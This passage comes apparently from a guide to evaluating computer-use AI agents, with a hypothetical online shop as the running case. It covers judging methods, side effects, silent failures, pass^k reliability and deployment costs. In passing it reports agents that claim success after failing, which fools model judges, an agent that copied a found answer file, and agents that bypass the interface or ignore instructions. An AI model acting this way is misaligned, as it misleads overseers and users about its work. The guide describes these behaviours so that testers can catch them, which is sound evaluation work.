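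People then need to try the disturbed tasks to check that they are still solvable. In the pilot study for *RealGUINoise*, four members of the research team first performed a sample of tasks and had to report any that the disturbance made impossible. The shop has 400 combinations of task, disturbance and width, so at two minutes each, one person can try them all in about 13 hours. The tester should use only the actions available to the agent. A single success shows that a combination is solvable. If the tester fails, a second person should try, because the first may have made a mistake.

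Solvable tasks can still be ambiguous. Three people checked 100 *WinDeskGround* items and judged that only 85% of the instructions described exactly one target. The shop could ask three people from outside the team to try a sample of perhaps 40 combinations. If they press different buttons in the same dialog, the shop should reword it or accept more than one response.

Some common situations make a task impossible to finish, such as a lost connection or a login prompt when the agent has no password. They belong in a separate test set, where the agent passes if it stops and tells the customer what is wrong. Mixing them with solvable tasks would penalise an agent for stopping when it should.

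## Judging whether a run succeeded

After testing different screens and disturbances, the shop has thousands of recordings and must decide which runs succeeded. A judging error can look like an effect of the screen. If the judge looks for a green "Saved" banner that appears only in the desktop layout, every successful phone run counts as a failure.

### Four ways to judge a leave request

Suppose an employee asks an agent to request paid leave for 7 and 8 July. A tester can read the requests stored in the leave system (the application's final state), compare the agent's answer with the expected text, ask an AI model to judge a recording of the run, or have a person review the recording. Each method can produce both false passes and false failures.

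| Method | Wrong pass | Wrong fail |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The request is correct, but the agent also cancelled leave booked for August | The check expects one two-day request, and the agent made two one-day requests |
| Comparing text | The agent writes "Leave requested for 7 and 8 July" but never pressed "Submit" | The agent writes "July 7–8" instead of "7 and 8 July" |
| Model judge | The agent stops at the review page and reports success, and the model accepts the claim | The confirmation is in a screenshot that the model didn't receive |
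| Human review | The reviewer overlooks that the agent chose unpaid leave | The reviewer reads the American dates "7/7–7/8" as 7 July to 7 August |

State checks suit tasks that change stored data. Comparing text suits questions with a short answer, such as how many days of leave remain. A model judge can handle varied wording but makes its own mistakes. Cristescu and colleagues cite a case from WebArena, a test of web agents, in which the judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as a match for "63 minutes".

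### Keeping the check independent of the layout

*UI-CUBE* includes tasks that involve submitting leave requests in an imitation of Workday, a personnel system. The page stores each submitted request in a list, with its type and dates. A test function searches this list for the right dates and returns a pass or fail. Because it checks the stored data rather than a button or banner, the same criteria apply at every resolution, and a layout-dependent check can't explain the drop in scores at 4K.

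The checks also ignore harmless differences in capitalization, spacing and order, but some complex tasks require the answer in JSON, a structured text format. People completed only 61.2% of the complex tasks, and Cristescu and colleagues list formatting mistakes among the reasons, so the score on those tasks partly measures formatting.

*UI-CUBE* reads data held in the browser, which on a real site may differ from what the server saved. The shop should therefore read the address from its customer database after each run.

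The check itself needs testing with wrong results. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, examined 603 checks written by coding models. All of them gave full marks to a correct reference answer. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the documents for 38 tasks. All 38 checks still passed the corrupted version, 25 of them with full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but it lowered the total score by at most 10.7% because it was averaged with many correct items.

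The shop can test its check on a result with the old postcode, one with a changed billing address and one with a duplicate entry. The check should fail each of them outright, even if every other detail is correct.

### Side effects and silent failures

Suppose an agent presses "Place order", the page responds slowly, and the agent presses again. The shop now has two orders. A check that looks for an order with the right item and address will pass the run, and the agent will probably report success.

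To catch unintended changes, the harness can copy the relevant data before and after the run and list every difference. The tester writes down which changes the task allows. For a task that places one order, these are exactly one new order and the matching reduction in stock. Any other change fails the run. Some fields, such as the last login time, change on every run, so the tester should do the task by hand first to find them.

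Checking the final data can still miss side effects. If the agent places an order twice and then cancels the duplicate, the order list may look right, but the customer has received two confirmation emails and perhaps a temporary charge. The check should also cover the email and payment logs.

Comparing the check's verdict with the agent's own report reveals silent failures. The table shows invented results for 200 runs.

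| | Right result, no side effects | Wrong result or side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | 168 | 14 |
| Agent reports a problem | 3 | 15 |

The 14 silent failures make up 7% of all runs and 7.7% of the runs the agent reported as successful. The 15 failures the agent reported are less harmful if they left the data unchanged, because the customer knows to try another way.

On other companies' sites, the tester can't read the database and has to look for side effects in the recording. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues look for these in a separate pass over the recording, because nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong. They assume that someone who wants a restaurant table will usually accept a different booking site, but that someone buying a product won't accept a warranty the agent added.

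### How far to trust models and people as judges

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 recordings that people had labelled. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. Across all judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one.

The judges relied more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. Each received the last five screenshots and a written record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Removing the text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while selecting different screenshots changed only 5–7%. An agent that confidently claims success after failing can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show the failure.

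Judging errors distort the measured success rate. If p is the true rate, s is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and f is the share of failed runs that it fails, the measured rate is

m = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

In *OSReward*, Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, had s = 99.8% and f = 46.3%. If the same rates applied to the shop's runs, a true success rate of 90% on the desktop would appear as 95% and a true rate of 60% on the phone would appear as 81%, so a 30-point loss would appear as 14 points. With Claude Opus 4.8 (s = 91.1%, f = 88.9%), the same true rates would appear as 83% and 59%, a loss of 24 points.

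A better judging procedure can pass fewer failed runs. In Rosset and colleagues' system, a model writes the criteria before it sees the recording, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. On 106 recordings labelled by outside reviewers, the system passed 8% of the failed runs, compared with 60% for the judge from WebVoyager and 40% for WebJudge. But it also rejected 31% of the successful runs, compared with 12% for each of the other two judges. On the researchers' own 140 recordings, it passed only 1% of the failed runs, but they had used that set to develop the system.

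Human verdicts aren't fully reliable either. When the outside reviewers saw the system's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Many had probably missed a real fault, though some may have deferred to the system.

The shop can use state checks for every run and a model to judge the agent's final message to the customer. Two people should independently review a random sample of both passes and failures. The shop can use their reviews to estimate s and f and correct the measured rate.

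### An audit of 150 failed runs

Published benchmarks have judging errors too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Runs | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
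|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Most of the errors were valid results marked as failures. In one WebArena run, for example, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. Some tasks were broken, including an OSWorld question about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

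OSWorld and WorkArena both check stored data, but OSWorld's checks rejected eight valid solutions and WorkArena's rejected none. Checking the final state therefore isn't enough if the check accepts only one of several correct results. WorkArena's result also comes from few runs. Even if 10% of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 verdicts would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

The audit left out runs scored as successes, so it doesn't show whether the benchmarks underrate or overrate agents overall. Suppose a benchmark passes 140 of 200 runs and fails 60. If 10.7% of the failures were actually successes, correcting them would add about six passes. If 5% of the passes were also wrong, correcting those would remove seven.

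Dong and colleagues also looked for the first decisive mistake in each of the 122 runs that had actually failed. Failures to check results or respond to feedback accounted for 39.3% of these mistakes, planning errors for 35.2%, and execution and grounding errors for 13.9%. The most common single problem, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

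These shares are approximate because the two models agreed only moderately on causes and because a missed click can start a loop of repeated actions. The audit didn't compare screen sizes, so grounding could matter more on a 4K screen.

Without screenshots, one model changed 12 of its audit verdicts and the other changed 13, and both found fewer of the wrongly rejected results. The shop should therefore keep every screenshot. It can also search its recordings automatically for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, although a slow page can produce the same pattern.

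### Step-by-step labels in OSWorld-Pro

A final verdict doesn't show where a run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. People labelled each step of recorded runs with the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress or completed it. Labelling took 5 to 20 hours per task, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the models in their main comparison. It matched the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for a second person.

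On *OSWorld-Pro*, Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks. The paper's abstract and introduction compare this with 83.4% on OSWorld, but the two scores probably come from different models. The results section attributes the 83.4% only to the top Opus model, and R&D World lists it for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 77.7% on *OSWorld-Pro*, so the gap for a single model is probably about six points.

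| Model | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer moves that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 82.7% | 51.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% |

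MiniMax M3 often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window, while the Claude and GPT models rarely did. Qwen 3.8 27B's clicks made progress nearly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks, so better clicking alone wouldn't make up the difference. Opus 4.8 was much better at dragging than Opus 4.7 but completed almost the same number of tasks.

The click figures measure grounding only indirectly, because they count an error both when a click misses the control the model intended and when it lands accurately on the wrong control, such as the wrong menu. Comparing the click with the intended control's outline, as in the layout tests, separates the two errors.

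Step labels also show wasted steps. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions. Step labels don't replace a final check, because a subgoal counts as completed if any step completed it, even if a later step undoes the work.

### Passing without using the interface

An agent that can use a terminal or run scripts in the browser may reach the right final state without using the graphical interface. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives examples from OSWorld 2.0. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the site's code, found where the page sends bookings, and sent a reservation there directly. To combine two images, it wrote a Python script instead of using the image editor GIMP.

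Steelman Labs argues that agents take these detours because they are bad at using interfaces. Some work is possible only through the interface, and bypassing it can have side effects the software's designers didn't plan for. The company also argues that clicking would be cheaper and more reliable. It is building a model for controlling interfaces, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

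One argument for counting a run as successful even if the agent bypasses the graphical interface is that users want the result. A customer who needs a hotel room doesn't care whether the agent pressed the button. Bypassing the interface can also take fewer steps. In *WeaveBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 did as well on OSWorld with only a command line as it did working from screenshots, and it averaged 14.3 turns per task instead of 29.0.

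An agent that avoids the graphical interface may still be able to use it. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) tested Gemini Flash models on the same tasks through a graphical interface and through direct commands. Scores differed by less than four points, and were higher with the graphical interface in two of the four competitions the tasks came from.

For the shop, a direct request is acceptable if customers' agents may send one and the server applies the same safeguards as the page. If only the page warns that an open order still uses an address, an agent that bypasses the page could delete the address without warning. But a run that bypasses the page doesn't show how screen size affects the agent, because the request is the same at 390 units as at 1,280.

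Some shortcuts don't produce what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to write two financial risk reports but found the answer file and copied it. D'Oro (2026) points out in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that if a benchmark never changes, a script that blindly replays successful runs can beat the model that produced them. Varying the layout and account data would expose such a script.

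### Recording the route

The harness should log every click, keystroke, command and script, with the time and a screenshot. The shop's server should log the requests it receives, so that a tester can spot an address change made without the agent opening the form. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends a single record for direct calls and interface actions. The page can also record actions. For example, *UI-CUBE*'s project board keeps a history that shows when a card was moved by drag and drop.

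A tester who wants to measure only how well an agent uses the interface has to prevent it from completing the task in other ways. *cua-speedrun* (2026) instructs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to operate the test desktop only through the supplied interface. An agent may ignore this instruction, so the harness should also remove the terminal and block the browser's developer tools.

The table shows invented results for 200 runs at each width with all routes open.

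| Viewport width | Passed using only the page | Passed with a script or direct request | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 units | 180 | 2 | 18 |
| 390 units | 138 | 44 | 18 |

The agent succeeded in 91% of runs at both widths, but on the phone layout it bypassed the page in 44 of its successful runs, about a quarter. Only 69% of all phone-layout runs succeeded through the page, though some of those 44 might have succeeded there too. To find out, the shop should repeat the test at both widths with the shortcuts blocked and everything else unchanged. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) similarly compares screen and command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications, keeping the goals, starting states and final checks the same.

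## Measuring how often success repeats

Even when a run is graded correctly, its result may not repeat. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 interface tasks twice from screenshots, with the same harness. It passed 52.5% both times, but 24 tasks went from pass to fail and another 24 from fail to pass. The agent therefore failed about one in six of the tasks it had passed in the first run.

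### Why the same task ends differently

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, the choice can change between runs, because rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Two of the runs, both at temperature zero, began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole folder and solved the task.

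Computer-use agents also react to small differences in the screen from one run to the next. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) lists clocks, notifications, cursor animations and drawing delays among the differences that remain after a clean reset. It describes two runs that shared their first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores. For websites, *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) identifies timeouts, slow pages and occasional server errors as further sources of variation.

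*cua-speedrun* gives a rough measure of how much timing affects whether success repeats. GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 OSWorld tasks five times with a harness of ordinary speed, which takes two to three seconds from an action to the next screenshot, and the outcome varied between attempts on two tasks. With a harness that took at most 28 milliseconds, sometimes too little time for a dialog to appear, the outcome varied on five tasks.

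Ambiguous instructions have a similar effect. In one OSWorld task, the agent must make Times New Roman the default font, which could mean the default for the open document or for all future ones. Only the second reading passes the check, so an agent that interprets the instruction differently from run to run will get inconsistent results. A customer of the online shop who writes "change my address" may mean the delivery address, the billing address or both.

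The agent may also change its plan between runs, editing the saved address in one and, in another, adding a new address and deleting the old one, which takes more steps and can leave a duplicate. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 in another, and attributes the difference to the number of decision points where runs can diverge.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

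Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the three usual measures for that task are

success rate = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all k succeed. A test's score is the average over its tasks. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where consistency matters more than eventually finding a solution.

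If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, its success rate on the task is 80%. Its pass@2 is 100%, because any two of the runs include a success, and its pass^2 is C(4, 2) / C(5, 2) = 6/10, or 60%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas assume no changes carry over from one run to the next. If the shop doesn't reset the test account, the new address will already be in place when the second run starts.

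Pass@k and pass^k distinguish a steady agent, which always solves the same 80% of tasks, from an erratic one with the same average success rate, which has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

| Agent | Success rate | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

If five customers ask the erratic agent for the same change, there is only a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) that all five get it.

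Raising the average success rate to the power of k gives the right pass^k only for the erratic agent. In general, pass^k is at least that high, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves this for runs that share a hidden condition. A large gap between the two numbers means success depends more on the task or conditions than on luck.

Real agents lie between the two extremes.

| Agent | Test | Runs per task | Success rate | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
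|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 50 OSWorld tasks | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | OSWorld | 10 | – | About 78% | About 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 507 business workflows | 20 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 507 business workflows | 20 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 507 business workflows | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on workflows in which they call business software directly instead of using a screen. Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 percentage points in success rate but by 30 in the share of workflows completed in all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B would look excellent if ranked by pass@20, the share of workflows completed at least once in 20 attempts, but it reliably completes only one workflow in nine.

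GPT-6 Astra's results in *cua-speedrun* were nearly consistent across repeated runs. It solved 42 of the 50 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six never. But these are short desktop tasks that it completed in about six batches of actions each, so runs had little opportunity to diverge.

### The repeated-execution study of April 2026

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of variation. They ran agents three times on each of 361 OSWorld tasks, then changed one factor and ran the agents again. The main models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, all of which now have successors. The experiments on randomness used three smaller models.

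The researchers used two paired tests: McNemar's test for whether a task succeeded in all three runs, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for each task's number of successes before and after a change. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains outweigh losses, so it also takes into account a task that improves from one success to two.

The table shows pass^3, except in its first row.

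| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, success rate | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Desktop's appearance changed between runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
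| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Removing the models' own randomness had mixed results. With temperature set to zero and computation unaffected by how requests are grouped, OpenCUA solved 20 more tasks in all three runs and UI-TARS-1.5 solved 19 more, but Qwen3-VL-8B solved 20 fewer. All three models still solved some tasks in only some of the runs. Since their choices no longer varied by chance, the remaining differences probably came from the screen and its timing.

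Giving the small models a fixed plan, written from the first screenshot, didn't help consistently either. Compared with ordinary runs, OpenCUA gained 23 tasks and Qwen lost one. The paper reports a gain of 14 for UI-TARS, but the pass^3 scores imply a gain of about six.

The appearance test changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icon style, time zone and position of the dock, the bar that holds program icons. Claude had a net loss of 20 tasks, a significant drop. The losses of ten for GPT-5 and one for Kimi could be chance, so the paper's conclusion that such changes reduce reliability rests mainly on Claude's result.

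Clarifying the instructions helped more. GPT-5 gained 48 tasks and Claude 22. Kimi's gain of nine wasn't significant, though its total number of successes rose significantly. Part of the gain comes from fixing faults in the benchmark, because GPT-5 wrote the clarifications with access to the scoring code. For example, one task's instruction was to find the addresses of five visa machines, but its check accepted exactly three, so agents failed every run until the instruction was changed to three.

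The feedback after a failed attempt had the same advantage, because the simulated user who gave it knew the check and told Claude exactly which system setting to change. The figures for these retries are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an agent would achieve by asking a real customer. They still support letting the shop's agent ask "delivery or billing address?" before it edits anything.

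**Stable plans.** A model compared successful and failed runs of each task and wrote a plan for the next attempts. GPT-5 improved with each revision, while Kimi improved at first and then slipped slightly. Claude got worse, which the researchers suspect is because it often works through code, and the screenshots used to write the plans didn't show the code's effects. Each plan came from earlier runs of the same task, so the gains apply to work that recurs. Address changes recur, but the shop would need a separate plan for each layout.

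### How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes a task of s steps with probability p^s, if errors are independent and never repaired. The table uses p = 99%. In the last column, the agent notices and repairs four in five errors, so 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error.

| Steps | No errors repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
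| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 53% |

The last row uses 318 steps, the average number of actions that Claude Opus 4.7 needed in *OSWorld 2.0*. An agent with 99% accuracy per step makes about three errors over that many steps, so its success depends almost entirely on whether it catches them.

An agent that is right on 99% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and at 99.9% the length it has an even chance of finishing rises to 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that modest gains in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. It also finds that real models' accuracy doesn't stay constant over a long task.

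Steps are harder in some tasks than in others. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its tasks and 98.1% in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it would complete about 36% of 318-step tasks, nearly all of them in the easier half. It would complete only 4% if its accuracy were 99% on every step.

Errors also cause further errors. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account may do everything after that correctly and still get every result wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. The number of steps at which agents break down also varies by field. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body can fail after a few steps, while web agents can handle a similar number.

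In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of workflows that take people under 45 minutes and none that take them over 163 minutes. Accumulating errors could cause this decline, but so could the harder steps that longer workflows contain. The shop should therefore measure success on its long tasks directly instead of calculating it from short ones.

### How many runs the shop needs

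Suppose the shop wants evidence that its agent changes the wrong address in fewer than 1% of runs. If n independent runs produce no such failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to plan tests of agents that manage computer networks. For a limit of 1%, the exact formula requires 299 runs. Fifty runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

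Each failure raises the number of runs required.

| Failures seen | Runs needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The shop should choose a row before it starts. If it plans 299 runs, sees one failure and continues to 473, the chance of approving an agent whose true failure rate is 1% rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends adding runs only while the target still looks reachable. This saves money, but the calculation then has to account for checking the results more than once.

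Comparing two versions of an agent requires a different calculation. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. They calculate that, with typical noise, each version needs nine runs of the whole test to give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the 5% significance level, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

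With only 40 tasks, the shop's scores can be much noisier. By the same criterion, five runs of every task would be enough to detect a change of about 11 points in an erratic agent that averages 80%. Detecting a five-point change would take about 25 runs per task, or fewer for a steadier agent.

### Why repeats can't replace more tasks

Two things are uncertain when the shop tests its agent: which tasks customers will bring, and how each attempt will turn out. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats them as two levels of sampling, and repeats reduce only the uncertainty about attempts. For T randomly chosen tasks with n runs each, the standard error of the average success rate is

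√((B + W/n) / T)

B is the variance of the success probability between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. For the steady agent, B is 0.16 and W is zero. For the erratic agent, B is zero and W is 0.16. The table shows what the same 200 runs achieve.

| Division of 200 runs | Standard error, steady agent | Standard error, erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
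| 40 tasks, five runs each | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 tasks, 20 runs each | 12.6 points | 2.8 points |

The shop learns nothing new about the steady agent by repeating a task, because every run of that task ends the same way. For Claude Opus 5's success rate on the business workflows, Li and colleagues calculate a standard error of 1.91 points across tasks. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would give 0.47 points, about a quarter of that. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, likewise notes that correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

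The limit on harm has the same problem. Suppose the agent always fails on 5% of customers' requests and never on the rest. A random sample of 40 requests would include none of the failing ones about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), and running each request eight times would then produce 320 successes and no failures. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 1%, although the true rate is 5%. To support a claim about customers' requests in general, the 299 runs should therefore be 299 different requests, with varying addresses, accounts and wording.

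Repeated runs are still the only way to learn which tasks are unpredictable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs that failed because of the test equipment. The shop could do the same with its 40 tasks to estimate pass^5, and run a few hundred varied requests once each to estimate the overall success rate.

### A separate estimate for each configuration

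An agent's results in one configuration are weak evidence of how it will perform in another. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on six platforms, with 48 tasks on each and the number of steps kept roughly comparable.

| | Linux | Windows | macOS | Web | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 70.8% | 81.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 77.1% | 33.3% |
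| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 18.8% |
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

Opus 5.5 did almost as well on Android as on Linux but half as well on iOS, so a small screen can't be the main reason for its low iOS score. The tasks and apps differ between platforms, and the study doesn't isolate the cause. Still, the shop has good reason to test iPhones and Android phones separately.

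With 48 tasks, the margins of error are wide, though narrower than in the 20-task tablet comparison. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is roughly 29% to 56% on iOS and 73% to 93% on Linux, so the difference between the platforms is still clear.

The shop's plan of 40 tasks and five runs gives 200 runs in each of its 13 configurations. If all 200 are free of harm, they support a harm rate below 1.5% on those tasks in that configuration. Lowering that limit to 1% in every configuration would take 299 harm-free runs in each, or 3,887 in all. If that is too many, the shop can run all 299 in the phone and desktop configurations that most customers use, plus any in which a mistake would be especially serious, and report the higher limit for the rest.

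## Deciding whether to deploy, and re-testing afterwards

Once the shop knows how often its agent succeeds, fails visibly and fails silently in each configuration, it can estimate how much the agent would save or cost there. The agent can be worth deploying on one screen but not on another.

### What the agent saves or costs on each screen

Suppose each success saves the shop $4 of staff time. A visible failure costs $2, because someone has to apologise and make the change by hand. A silent failure costs an average of $150 to cover the lost parcel, its replacement and the complaint. The table shows invented results for 10,000 tasks on each kind of device.

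| | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 9,200 (92%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| Visible failures | 600 (6%) | 1,400 (14%) |
| Silent failures | 200 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
| Savings | $36,800 | $32,000 |
| Losses from visible failures | $1,200 | $2,800 |
| Losses from silent failures | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Net result | +$5,600 | −$60,800 |

The phone agent saves almost as much as the desktop agent, but its losses are three times as large. Silent failures cause nearly all the losses on both devices.

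If the success rates stay the same, the desktop agent breaks even when 2.4% of its runs fail silently, and the phone agent when 1.9% do. The desktop agent's rate of 2% is only slightly below its break-even point. If that 2% comes from four silent failures in 200 runs, the true rate could be as high as 5%, and the shop would then lose $38,800.

A confirmation step, in which the customer approves or rejects the new address before the agent presses "Save", could change the result. Suppose the step costs $0.20 per task in extra support and abandoned requests, customers never reject a correct change, and every silent failure they catch becomes a visible one.

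| Silent failures caught | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation step | +$5,600 | −$60,800 |
| 50% | +$18,400 | −$18,400 |
| 80% | +$27,280 | +$8,240 |
| 95% | +$31,720 | +$21,560 |

On phones, customers have to catch at least 71% of the silent failures for the agent to break even. The shop could also reduce the cost of silent failures, for example by emailing the customer an undo link and waiting an hour before sending a parcel to a new address. If this lowered the average cost from $150 to about $48, the phone agent would break even without any confirmation step.

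An average of $150 can include a few much worse cases, such as a parcel that reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner. So the shop should keep its separate limit on harm even if the total is positive.

### Five ways to respond to the results

| Decision | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy without restrictions | Serves every customer with the least friction | Exposes customers to configurations where the agent fails or nobody has tested it |
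| Restrict to tested screens | Keeps the desktop savings and avoids the phone losses | Excludes most of the shop's sessions, which are on phones |
| Fix the viewport in a virtual machine | Gives every customer a configuration that passed | Costs more to run, and the server needs access to the customer's account |
| Require confirmation before irreversible actions | Can make a losing configuration worthwhile | Works only if people read what they approve |
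| Withhold | Prevents all harm from the agent | Gives up the savings, and leaves customers who need help without it |

To restrict the agent to tested screens, the harness has to check the viewport size before the task and before each action, in case it changes midway. If the new size is outside the tested range, the agent should stop and hand over the task.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, which here runs on the shop's server with a fixed screen size. The customer types the request on a phone, but the agent works on the desktop page. If phone customers ask for the same kinds of changes as desktop customers, 10,000 phone tasks should go from losing $60,800 to gaining roughly $5,600, the same as desktop tasks, minus the cost of the machines.

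This works well for the shop because it owns the website and can give the agent a session that only allows address changes. On another company's site, the customer might have to hand over a password, and Anthropic advises against giving the model access to login details. A virtual machine also can't stop pop-ups or redesigns from confusing the agent.

A sensible choice for this shop would be to require confirmation on both desktops and phones, and to serve phone customers through a virtual machine. If the virtual machine is too expensive, the shop should withhold the phone version until tests show that customers catch well over 71% of silent failures.

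### When people stop reading confirmations

Confirmation is less effective when people have to approve too many actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents damage.

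The second problem is easier to fix. The shop's confirmation should show the old and new delivery addresses and state that the billing address will stay the same. The harness should take these details from the request that the page is about to send, not from the agent's summary, because an agent that has opened the wrong address may mistakenly report that it opened the right one.

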